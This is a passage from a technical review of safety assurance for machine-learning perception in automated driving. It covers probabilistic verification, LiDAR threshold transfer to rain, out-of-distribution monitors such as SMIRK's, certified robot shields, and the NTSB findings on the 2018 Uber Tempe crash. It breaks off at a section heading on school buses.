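Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, respond to this problem by making the assumption itself something to measure. They first put a confidence interval around every error probability in the table. A model checker then picks the most harmful probabilities within those intervals and calculates a minimum chance of success, 1 − β. Before using the system in a new environment, the developer collects data there and estimates how likely it is that the new error probabilities still lie within the old intervals. This second probability is 1 − γ. The guarantee then has two levels:

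P[ P(the system succeeds in the new environment) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ.

Suppose the old interval for the rate of a certain mistake is 2% to 6%. The developer tests 100 images in the new environment and finds 4 mistakes. If all error rates are treated as equally likely before the test, Bayes' rule gives a 68% chance that the true rate lies in the interval. With 40 mistakes in 1,000 images, the chance is above 99%. With 15 in 100, it is below 0.1%, so the test results don't support the old guarantee.

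The method separated the test cases well in a simulated task where an agent must reach a target despite noisy estimates of its position. The confidence 1 − γ was between 65% and 78% in four datasets from the original environment and zero in ten shifted environments. However, the agent succeeded in every original run and in at most about half of the shifted ones, so ordinary testing would also have revealed the difference. Peper and colleagues left out the smaller shifts, where a developer would most need the method, because they could not clearly label them as inside or outside the original model.

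Their camera-based test is a simulated car that must reach the top of a hill. They report a 99.91% chance of success from two starting states. In both, the car is already at or near top speed and at most about four time steps from the goal, so its camera has little time to cause a failure.

The reported confidence is also weaker than the formula suggests. The guarantee requires the error probabilities in every state to lie within their intervals, but the experiments use the median over all states. Half the states can be worse than the median, and one bad position is enough for an aircraft to leave the taxiway. If the states are independent, 99% confidence in each of the target task's 576 states would give only about 0.3% confidence in all of them together. Peper and colleagues chose the median because some states had very few data points. More data could partly fix this.

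Someone also has to collect data in the new environment first. If the developer chooses that environment because of a known difference, such as a wet taxiway, the scenario is already known on the identification reading, and the method helps determine how the system responds there. If the data come from a random sample of ordinary operation, a sudden drop in confidence could be the first sign of a condition that nobody had thought of. An engineer would still have to look through the images to identify it.

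## A LiDAR detector taken into rain and to far distance

Error rates measured in one environment may not hold in another, so a detector that meets a performance target in one environment may miss it in another. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, asked whether meeting a target at near distance or in clear weather is evidence that a detector will meet it at far distance or in rain. Their detector finds cars with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points.

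They tested a statistical guarantee, which limits the detector's average error over a data distribution, meaning the mix of distances, weather and places that the recordings came from. A formal proof would cover every input in a declared set, but under a statistical guarantee the detector can still fail on individual scans. Patel and Jung point out that the example of a statistical argument in ISO 21448 assumes a single environment and leaves open what holds in another.

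A formal proof would be hard to obtain here, partly because, as Watson and colleagues note, realistic sensors are hard to model under environmental disturbances. Rain is one such disturbance. According to *RESOLVE* (2026), which describes a dataset of roadside scans, raindrops weaken the laser echo and shorten LiDAR's detection range.

### Four networks and two uncertainty indicators

Patel and Jung trained four networks of the same design, PointPillars, from different random starting values. The four networks form an ensemble, which reports a car only if at least three of them draw boxes that overlap enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together.

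Two indicators measure how uncertain a detection is:

- The spatial indicator is 1 minus the average IoU over all pairs of boxes.
- The existence indicator is 1 minus the average confidence of the four networks, where a network without a box counts as zero.

If three networks report a car with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the fourth reports nothing, the existence indicator is 1 − 2.4/4 = 0.4. If the three pairs of boxes have IoUs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the spatial indicator is 0.3.

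The detector rejects every detection whose indicator exceeds a threshold τ and passes the rest to the software that plans the vehicle's path. A detection is wrong if its box doesn't match any human-annotated car with an IoU of at least 0.5. A wrong detection may be a phantom car that makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily, or a real car in the wrong place.

The performance target limits the false acceptance proportion. For each frame (one point cloud), Patel and Jung calculate the share of accepted detections that are wrong, then average these shares over all frames. A frame without accepted detections counts as zero. If one of ten accepted detections is wrong in one frame, and the only accepted detection is wrong in another, the proportion is (10% + 100%)/2 = 55%, although only 2 of the 11 detections are wrong.

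They set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. They also tried 5% and 10%, which are not performance targets, to see where the method would start to give results.

### Selecting a threshold

The method for choosing τ comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*. It guarantees that

P(false acceptance proportion at the chosen τ ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where α is the limit and δ is an error probability that the developer chooses, here 5%.

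The developer fixes a list of candidate thresholds in advance and tests them in order, starting with the lowest. A candidate passes if results as good as its own would occur at most 5% of the time when the true proportion is above α. The developer stops at the first failure and keeps the last candidate that passed. Without this stopping rule, testing 100 candidates at 5% each could let several bad ones through. With it, a bad candidate can be chosen only if the first bad one on the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

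A candidate also needs a safety margin. One of the samples Patel and Jung used for selection has 1,917 clear-weather frames. By their formula, a candidate tested on this sample needs a measured proportion of about 8.5% or less to meet the 10% limit. The calculation assumes that the frames are independent draws from one distribution.

### Moving the threshold to another condition

Some methods extend such guarantees to new conditions without a fresh test, but they help little with rain. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes reweighting the original data, which works if the developer knows how much more or less common each input is in the new condition and the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Reweighting could correct for a known change in the mix of near and far cars, but not for rain if the original data contain none.

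Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) note in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that the bound for a related method loosens by the total variation distance between the old and new data. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a program can tell rainy scans from clear ones with 95% accuracy on an equal mix of the two, the distance is at least 0.9. A bound of 1% then becomes at least 91%, which is useless.

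Patel and Jung therefore keep the threshold unchanged and test it in the new condition. They calculate a confidence interval for the proportion of false acceptances there, which leads to one of three outcomes.

| Outcome | Position of the interval | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Entirely at or below the limit | May use the threshold, if enough real cars still reach the planning software |
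| Not applicable | Entirely above the limit | Select a new threshold, restrict the function, or compensate in tracking, sensor fusion or planning |
| Not determined | Contains the limit | Record more independent data and treat the condition as unverified |

If the data are independent, the probability of a wrong "applicable" or "not applicable" outcome is at most 2.5%. A safety argument that relies on several outcomes has to divide the error probability among them. The "not applicable" outcome is also the kind of partly fulfilled requirement that developers must report under ISO/PAS 8800.

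Using a separate threshold for rain also requires the car to know that it's raining. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from camera images alone, but their estimators could not isolate fog.

### Results counted in frames

The data come from KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe with a 64-beam LiDAR, and nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore with a 32-beam LiDAR. Patel and Jung separated near detections from far ones at the median distance, about 35 metres on KITTI and 21 metres on nuScenes. They repeated each test on five random splits of the same frames.

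At the 1% limit, moving the spatial threshold from nuScenes to KITTI was the only transfer that was "not applicable" on all five divisions. Moving the spatial threshold from near to far on KITTI failed on one division, and moving the existence threshold from far to near on nuScenes failed on three. No transfer between clear weather and rain failed at this limit.

Failures were more common at 10%. Transfers into far distance and into rain failed on at least four of the five divisions for at least one indicator, while transfers in the opposite directions passed on all five. The divisions reuse the same recordings, so their results are not independent.

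| Transfer | Indicator | AUROC | Share of all detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual score for how well an indicator separates correct from wrong detections. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher indicator value than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

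In rain, AUROC did not fall, but the false acceptance proportion rose from 9% to 17% at a threshold selected for the 10% limit. Much of this rise can be explained by the larger share of detections that were wrong in rain. Suppose the threshold accepts 72% of correct detections and 20% of wrong ones in both kinds of weather. If 33% of all detections are wrong, about 12% of the accepted ones are wrong, and if 42% are wrong, this rises to about 17%. These results match the shares that Patel and Jung measured when they pooled the accepted detections from all frames. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of detections that are wrong, so it can't show this change. The average over frames rose even more because the wrong detections were also spread differently across frames.

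The failure on KITTI is more surprising, since the spatial indicator separated correct from wrong detections much better there. But its values were lower for both kinds, so the threshold from nuScenes accepted about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes. This transfer was a control, with a separately trained ensemble for each dataset, and it doesn't isolate the effect of any road condition.

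The rain result doesn't isolate rain either, because the rainy scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic. Such differences can even reverse the apparent effect of weather. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) found that LiDAR detectors did better as snowfall grew heavier. Falling snow did hurt detection on one dataset, where removing it from the scans improved the results. But the cars in the heavy-snow scans reflected more laser points, which made them easier to detect. A developer who looked only at the "heavy snow" label could wrongly conclude that snow is harmless.

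### What the passing thresholds discarded

At the 1% limit, the thresholds that passed a transfer kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds selected in the new condition itself did little better, with medians of at most 33%, so the strict limit is probably a bigger problem than the transfer. The spatial threshold moved from KITTI to nuScenes kept almost nothing. It passed because frames without accepted detections count as zero.

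The 29% also excludes cars that the ensemble already missed. On nuScenes, where Patel and Jung trained the networks for only about half the usual time, the ensemble matched 39.8% of the annotated cars before any threshold. Keeping 29% of those would leave about 12% of the annotated cars. A missed car can be more dangerous than a phantom, so Patel and Jung require a second target for the share of real cars that reach the planning software.

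Conversely, a detector can meet a target for missed objects but raise many false alarms. Taylor and colleagues calibrated a camera detector to miss at most 20% of objects on clear days, but at night it missed 28% to 36%. New thresholds brought the misses back within the limit, but the detector then raised 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

### Frames and recorded sequences

All these outcomes depend on counting each frame as an independent observation. nuScenes has an annotated frame every half second in scenes of about 20 seconds, so the around 40 frames in a scene show the same street and often the same parked cars.

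In an invented example, every car the detector reports on one in 20 rainy streets is a reflection, and it makes no mistakes on the other streets. The actual false acceptance proportion is 5%. A tester who records 12 rainy streets has a 54% chance of recording none of the bad ones, and would then have 480 frames without an error. If the frames were independent, that would be enough to show that the proportion is below 1%.

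The minimum comes from the same calculation that gave an upper limit for TaxiNet's unobserved mistake. To show with error probability δ′ that the proportion is at most α, the developer needs *n* independent units without a single error, where

*n* ≥ ln δ′ / ln(1 − α).

At a limit of 1%, selecting a threshold with δ′ = 0.05 takes at least 299 units, and testing it with δ′ = 0.025 takes at least 368. A single wrong detection raises these minimums. The same arithmetic applies to kilometres driven without an accident.

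The nuScenes validation data contain only 150 scenes, and the KITTI data only 45 drives. When Patel and Jung counted these recorded sequences instead of individual frames, the data could not establish any of the three target limits or show that any transfer had failed. Of 240 outcomes, 168 were "applicable" or "not applicable" when they counted frames, but only five were when they counted sequences, all of them passes at 10% on nuScenes.

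There is even less data for rain, with 24 daylight scenes and at most 12 in each part. Even if all 12 scenes were flawless, they would support a limit no lower than about 22%. The measured proportion of 17% came from 414 test frames, which gives an interval of roughly 13% to 22% if the frames are independent. If 12 independent sequences had the same average, the interval would run from about 1% to 55%.

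Patel and Jung also tried keeping whole sequences together while still counting frames. The consistent failures returned, so the counting method explains why they had disappeared.

Frames from one scene are correlated but not identical, so the effective number of independent frames lies between the number of scenes and the number of frames. A rule of thumb from survey statistics estimates it by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per scene and ρ is the correlation between them. The 414 rain frames come from 24 scenes, or about 17 per scene. With a correlation of just 0.1, they are equivalent to about 160 independent frames. To be equivalent to 368, they would need a correlation below about 0.008, which is hard to believe for pictures of the same street.

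Other work supports the stricter count. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the same 6,019 nuScenes frames and resamples whole scenes because frames within a scene are strongly correlated. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a prediction method for grouped data. The method needs at least 99 calibration groups to give an informative prediction with 99% coverage for a new group, however many observations each group contains.

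Even scenes may not be fully independent. The 1,000 scenes in *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) come from only 84 recording logs, and scenes from the same log share the day and the weather. About 19% of the annotated frames show rain, which suggests around 190 rainy scenes. That is still fewer than 299, and 700 of the 1,000 scenes are training data.

NVIDIA's *Which open AV datasets are the largest available for training self-driving models* describes a larger collection, with 1,727 hours of driving in 25 countries. For this test, annotating one frame from each of 667 rainy drives would be far more useful than annotating 40 frames from each of 24.

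Demonstrating a failure can take much less data. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) measured the share of pedestrians a camera detector finds in different combinations of weather and light. The detector found 65% overall but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. If its true rate in that fog were also 65%, the probability of it finding five or fewer would be below 1 in 10,000. This assumes that the 22 pedestrians are independent observations, but several may have been in the same picture.

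### Rain as a known condition with an unknown response

Patel and Jung named rain as a potential triggering condition before they ran any test, so rain was already known if identifying a condition is enough to make it known. If the detector's response must also be known, rain was unknown and remains so for this detector, because the recorded sequences are too few to show whether the detector meets any target limit.

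More data would not sort individual scenarios into the four areas either. Each outcome concerns only the detector, and a detector with an average failure rate of 1% could still fail every time on a particular kind of rainy street if such streets are rare enough.

They do show that a threshold which meets the limit in clear weather and in rain meets it under any mix of the two, if each kind of weather looks the same in operation as in the recordings. This covers only the listed conditions. If 5% of the frames in operation come from unrecorded snow, the overall proportion could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6%. A random sample of ordinary driving would probably include some of that snow, but Caesar and colleagues hand-picked interesting scenes.

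### Which lessons apply to formal proofs

When somebody adds rain to a list of conditions, the verifier has to run again on a set that contains rainy scans, because a formal proof about clear scans doesn't cover them. *Case Study* (2019) gives an example with verified neural network controllers for a LiDAR-guided racing car. The LiDAR model was fairly accurate except where a surface reflected a laser ray away, which made an obstacle disappear from the scan. About 10% of the real car's runs were unsafe even with most reflective surfaces covered, and it crashed more often when they were uncovered.

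Formal properties also need a second requirement, because a network that never reports a car satisfies any property that forbids only false alarms. Similarly, a threshold that rejects everything meets the limit on false acceptances.

A proof doesn't depend on how many rainy drives anyone has recorded or how similar their frames are, so the minimum number of recordings doesn't apply to it. A developer can also check whether a recorded scan lies in the verified domain, but can't tell from a single scan which distribution it came from.

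How observations are counted also matters when a proof relies on measured error rates. For the taxiing aircraft, the upper limit of 0.14% on the rate of an error that never appeared was calculated as if the 2,101 images were independent. If those images came from 20 taxi runs and each run counted as one observation, the limit would be about 14%.

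## Pedestrian braking with a monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs

A proof or a test campaign covers only some of the situations a car will meet, but a developer can add a monitor that checks for the rest while the car is driving. The developer then argues that the car is safe because the function works inside a domain, the monitor detects inputs outside it, and the system switches to a fallback when that happens. If the monitor were perfect, the developer wouldn't need to know which scenarios lie outside the domain.

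Most monitors of this kind are out-of-distribution monitors, which flag inputs unlike the training data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for a braking system with one. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK is open-source software that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. Its Swedish developers worked from a draft of ISO 21448 and from AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning. They restricted the operational design domain to a car driving at up to 70 km/h on a rural single-lane road, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

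When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a detection network with about 7.5 million parameters searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, the monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The car brakes only if the monitor accepts the detection and the detection passes a simple plausibility check.

The monitor therefore cancels braking when it rejects an input. Borg and colleagues chose this design because of how they rated the two main hazards. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe, but judged that the driver could still brake in that case, whereas the driver could not counteract the car braking for something harmless.

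The monitor checks only pedestrians that the detector has already found, so it can prevent needless braking but can't help when an unknown scenario makes the detector miss a person.

### What the monitor rejected

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so SMIRK rejects a detection if the average squared error exceeds 0.004. The monitor is off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were unreliable.

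An independent group tested SMIRK on 208,884 simulated images that the developers had not used. The limits in the table come from the written requirements.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

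Neither version of SMIRK meets all of its written requirements. The detector alone produces too many false detections. Adding the monitor fixes this, but then too many sequences contain repeated misses. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK meets the sequence requirement, but their results table allows 3% of sequences to fail, while the written requirement allows only 1%.

Within 50 metres, the monitor rejected 2,762 pedestrians that the detector had found correctly. Of these, 2,546 were male, and the only male adult in this test set was a road worker. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the worker probably looked unfamiliar. If he appears in a third of the images within 50 metres, as the design of the test set suggests, the monitor rejected him in about 8% of them. That alone exceeds the 7% limit. SMIRK must also meet a separate requirement to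 identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

The developers' own test had given little warning. It used a casually dressed woman and a man in business casual clothes, and the monitor added only 20 misses within 50 metres.

Full driving tests didn't reveal the problem either. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, avoided a collision in 23, and never braked for a cone, cube or other simple shape. But only four of the 25 scenarios included the road worker. If the monitor rejects him one time in twelve, there is about a 70% chance that it would accept him in all four. A wrong rejection would matter because SMIRK never reconsiders an object it has rejected. At 70 km/h the first check comes at about 78 metres, where the monitor rejected no pedestrians in the image test. The risk is therefore mainly at speeds below 45 km/h or when someone steps out late.

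*PCICF* (2025) extends SMIRK's dataset to groups of up to three pedestrians, because single pedestrians don't represent city crossings well enough. A group lies outside SMIRK's operational design domain, but a monitor that checks one cropped figure at a time may not detect the others. Borg and colleagues relied on testing rather than formal verification because testing was much more mature for a network like theirs. Verifiers have since proved limited properties of a small object detector.

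### The arithmetic of a monitor

Let *q* be the share of inputs outside the domain, *m* the share of those that the monitor wrongly accepts, and *a* the share of inputs inside the domain that it wrongly rejects. Then:

- share of all inputs that reach the function unproved = *qm*
- share of all inputs for which the function is off = *q*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *q*)*a*.

If 13% of inputs lie outside the domain, as in the worked example, and the monitor accepts a tenth of those, 1.3% of all inputs still reach the function without being covered by the proof. If the monitor also wrongly rejects 5% of the inputs inside the domain, the function is off for 11.7% + 4.35%, or about 16%, of all inputs. More than a quarter of these rejections are false alarms.

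A stricter threshold lowers *m* but raises *a*, sometimes by a lot. Henriksson and colleagues tested three monitors on four networks trained on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. To catch 95% of the images from an unfamiliar collection of everyday photographs, the monitors had to reject between 46% and 72% of the familiar ones. At those rates, only 0.65% of inputs in the example would reach the function without being covered by the proof, but the function would be off for 52% to 75% of all inputs. A modern driving monitor may do much better, because these results are older and come from such small images.

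They also show how much *m* depends on the kind of outlier. On one network, all three monitors generally rated random noise as more familiar than real photographs. Catching 95% of the noise would have meant rejecting at least 97% of the real photographs on that network, and 3% to 10% on another.

A developer can measure *m* only for the outliers in a test. The 13% in the worked example includes the 3% with unmodelled reflections. If the monitor accepts all the reflections but catches every other outlier, 3% of inputs reach the function without being covered by the proof, yet the developer measures a miss rate of zero in a test that contains no reflections. This is realistic because the monitor and the detector may have learned from the same images and have the same gaps.

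### Recent results in driving

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a different kind of monitor, which checks the detector's output against a written rule. The rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres to keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 simulated runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the safety requirement in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of those. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which puts the true false-alarm rate below about 3.6% with 95% confidence.

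The detection rate of 94% comes from only 31 failures, so the true rate for such runs could plausibly be as low as 79%. The monitor never compares an image with the training data, so this rate also doesn't measure how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. In the two failures it missed, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that forbids the label "statue" when the object is a pedestrian. That works in a simulator, where the identity of every object is available, but a car on the road would need another source for this information.

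*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents a method for finding unexpected objects such as fallen branches and armchairs. It avoids an error made by two older methods, which wrongly flagged tree trunks in forests. An average false-alarm rate can hide such errors. A car with one of the older monitors might lose its pedestrian braking for an entire drive through a forest, even if false alarms were rare elsewhere.

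### Familiar images and proved images

The proof raises a question that even a perfect out-of-distribution monitor would not settle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes the operational design domain from the part of it that a network has learned. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, though the network may not have learned that sign from a few training images.

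The verified domain differs from both the training data and the set of inputs the monitor accepts. A monitor can therefore correctly identify whether an input resembles the training data, yet accept an input the proof doesn't cover or reject one it does.

| | Inside the verified domain | Outside the verified domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Resembles the training data** | The function runs and the proof applies | The function runs without a proof |
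| **Does not resemble it** | The function switches off unnecessarily | The function switches off as intended |

If the proofs cover only pixel balls around recorded photographs, almost every ordinary image on a clear day falls in the upper right cell. The monitor correctly accepts the image as familiar, but no proof covers it. The miss rate *m* in the formula must therefore be measured against the verified domain, and in this case it could be close to 100%.

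Checking directly whether a live image is in the verified domain would solve this, but the car usually lacks the information to do so. To decide whether the image lies on the line between a clear view and a foggy one, the car would need the clear view from exactly the same position. It could compare the image with every photograph at the centre of a pixel ball, but a moving car would almost never find a close enough match. If an image generator defines the domain, the car would have to find settings that reproduce the live image exactly, and such settings may not exist even for the generator's training images.

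A verifier could instead analyse a new pixel ball around each live image. For an unlabelled image, this would show at most that the answer is stable. The analysis would also have to keep up with the camera, which for SMIRK means finishing within a tenth of a second.

### When switching off is hazardous

The argument also needs a fallback that is safer than the unproved function. If the fallback is to switch off an emergency brake, the system won't brake when the radar predicts a collision. SMIRK leaves the response to the driver, but it has no driver interface to tell them that it has rejected a pedestrian.

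Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, made the opposite choice. Their simulated car brakes if the detector finds an obstacle or if the monitor finds the image unfamiliar. They trained both networks on images with little or no rain and treated heavier rain as unfamiliar. Their measure of risk is

*R* = 3 × P(no braking for a hazard) + 1 × P(braking without a hazard).

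Adding the monitor and retuning the detector lowered *R* from 0.634 to 0.210, a reduction of two thirds. The abstract gives the reduction as 42.3%, which is the difference in percentage points. Most of the remaining risk came from needless braking, so the car would brake without a hazard on more than a tenth of the images. Braking counts as needless if the road ahead is empty, even when the monitor correctly flags rain as unfamiliar.

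The result depends heavily on the weights. If needless braking also had a weight of 3, because a truck was following closely, the remaining risk would at least double. Yuhas and Easwaran give needless braking a low weight, while Borg and colleagues designed their monitor to prevent it. Which of them is right depends on the traffic behind the car and on how well a driver can take over, so a better monitor wouldn't settle the question.

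An earlier alarm would allow a gentler fallback. A car that detects fog, for example, could slow down long before it meets a pedestrian. SMIRK's first monitor examined the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But it couldn't tell a pedestrian from a cone, because each takes up so little of the image. The developers replaced it with a monitor that examines only the detected object, though a car would probably need both.

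### Robots that can check the verified domain

Membership is much easier to check when the verified network has only a few numeric inputs. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits a robot's controller into two networks. A large network summarises images and instructions as a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, chooses the action from this summary and safety readings, which for indoor driving are 11 distances from a LiDAR sensor.

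The verifier analyses only the small network. It divides the possible inputs into boxes, each with a lower and an upper limit for every number, and certifies the boxes in which the small network avoids unsafe actions whatever the large network outputs. While driving, the robot can check whether its current numbers lie in a certified box. If they do, it carries out the small network's action. Otherwise a shield, a program that checks actions against the safety rules, replaces any unsafe action with a safe one.

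| Task | Certified share of input space | Violation rate without shield | Steps with a replaced action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, pretrained controller | 91.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

With the shield, no violations occurred in any of these simulations, but the pretrained controller reached its goal in 68% of runs instead of 80%. On a physical robot, the collision rate over 18 runs fell from 27.8% to zero, and the success rate did not drop. Zero collisions in 18 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

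The certificate is probabilistic. In the simulations, the target was 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. But a robot doesn't visit all parts of the input space equally often. If it spends up to 20 times as much time in some regions as an even spread would give, the paper's formula allows violations in up to 7.9% of steps for the custom indoor controller.

*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) maps the unsafe regions instead. The method searches around situations in which the robot acted unsafely during training, then adds a layer that corrects the robot's speed and turning to avoid those regions and any detected obstacles. In tests on a real robot, the average collision rate over ten trajectories fell from 24.9% to zero. Corsi and colleagues' shield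 is more cautious about the unknown because it checks everything outside the certified boxes, whereas a search around past failures may miss unsafe regions elsewhere.

An emergency brake could use the same approach for distance and closing speed, but those numbers don't show whether the object is a pedestrian. Corsi and colleagues exclude safety rules that depend on recognising what an object is.

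### What a monitor reveals about unknown scenarios

A certificate for the small network can cover obstacles that no engineer has thought of, just as the fog proof in the worked example also covered smoke. To claim credit for such cases, a developer needs to know how often inputs lie in certified boxes during ordinary operation. The robot can record this frequency, which developers can rarely determine for camera images.

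This credit depends on the sensor measuring the obstacle correctly. Eleven rays across 180 degrees are 18 degrees apart, so at one metre an obstacle up to about 30 centimetres wide can fit between two of them. The readings may then lie in a certified box even though the robot is driving into a table leg.

An out-of-distribution monitor can't give the same credit, but its alarms can help engineers discover scenarios. If SMIRK's developers had looked through the rejected images, they would have found the road worker and could have added people like him to the training data. On the identification reading, such a discovery would move the scenario out of the unknown area, provided the car stores the image and an engineer examines it. Scenarios that the monitor wrongly accepts raise no alarm, so engineers can't discover them this way.

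## Crashes and recalls that revealed missing requirements

A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can't help when the sensors detect an object but the software responds wrongly because nobody specified the right response. Driving on public roads has revealed several such hazards. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a pedestrian more than five seconds before it killed her. In 2025 and 2026, driverless Waymo taxis stopped for school buses and then passed them, and drove into floodwater they had detected. To prevent any of these events, a proof would have had to cover the right inputs, establish the right property and connect that property to the vehicle's behaviour.

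### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself with an experimental system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed, and a human operator was behind the wheel. It had been travelling at about 45 mph and hit her at 39 mph.

The table follows the reconstruction in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

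| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
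| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Every time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow that lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over. The system would then brake hard only if doing so could still prevent a collision. By then braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

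A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would probably have given the car enough room to stop. The car was then about 50 metres from the point of impact, based on its recorded speeds. Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its increase to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, and ignoring any delay in the brakes, the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

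### A known scenario that the design left out

ISO had not yet published its SOTIF specification, but its vocabulary fits the crash well.

| Insufficiency | Kind | Triggering condition |
|---|---|---|
| The classification kept changing | Performance | A person pushing a bicycle across the road |
| The system discarded earlier positions | Specification | A moving object that is hard to classify |
| The system did not assume that a pedestrian might cross | Specification | A pedestrian away from a crosswalk |
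| The system did not brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact | Specification | A hazard that the system recognises too late |

The first row is less certain than the others. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to a design that did not consider jaywalkers. Elsewhere, it found that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. It also describes classification as challenging.

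On the identification reading, jaywalking was a known scenario before the crash. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber trained operators for such encounters. Uber may have relied on the operators to handle jaywalking, but the software still had no requirement to expect it.

A proof about the classifier might have helped, because if the system had kept classifying the woman as a pedestrian, it might have predicted from her movement that she would cross. The verified domain would have had to include people pushing bicycles, and the property would have had to require the label "pedestrian" in every scan. A proof that the label stays the same would not have been enough, because until 1.5 seconds before impact, whenever the system kept a label long enough to predict a moving path, it predicted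 that she would travel along the next lane.

The design mistakenly treated unknown objects as stationary. If an engineer had taken the property to be verified from that design, the verifier would have confirmed that the path prediction followed it, and the car would still have hit the pedestrian. The property needed to require that the predicted paths include crossing the road.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber had mostly changed the rules the software followed, and no proof about the old rules would have prompted those changes.

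### Cars that stopped for school buses and drove on

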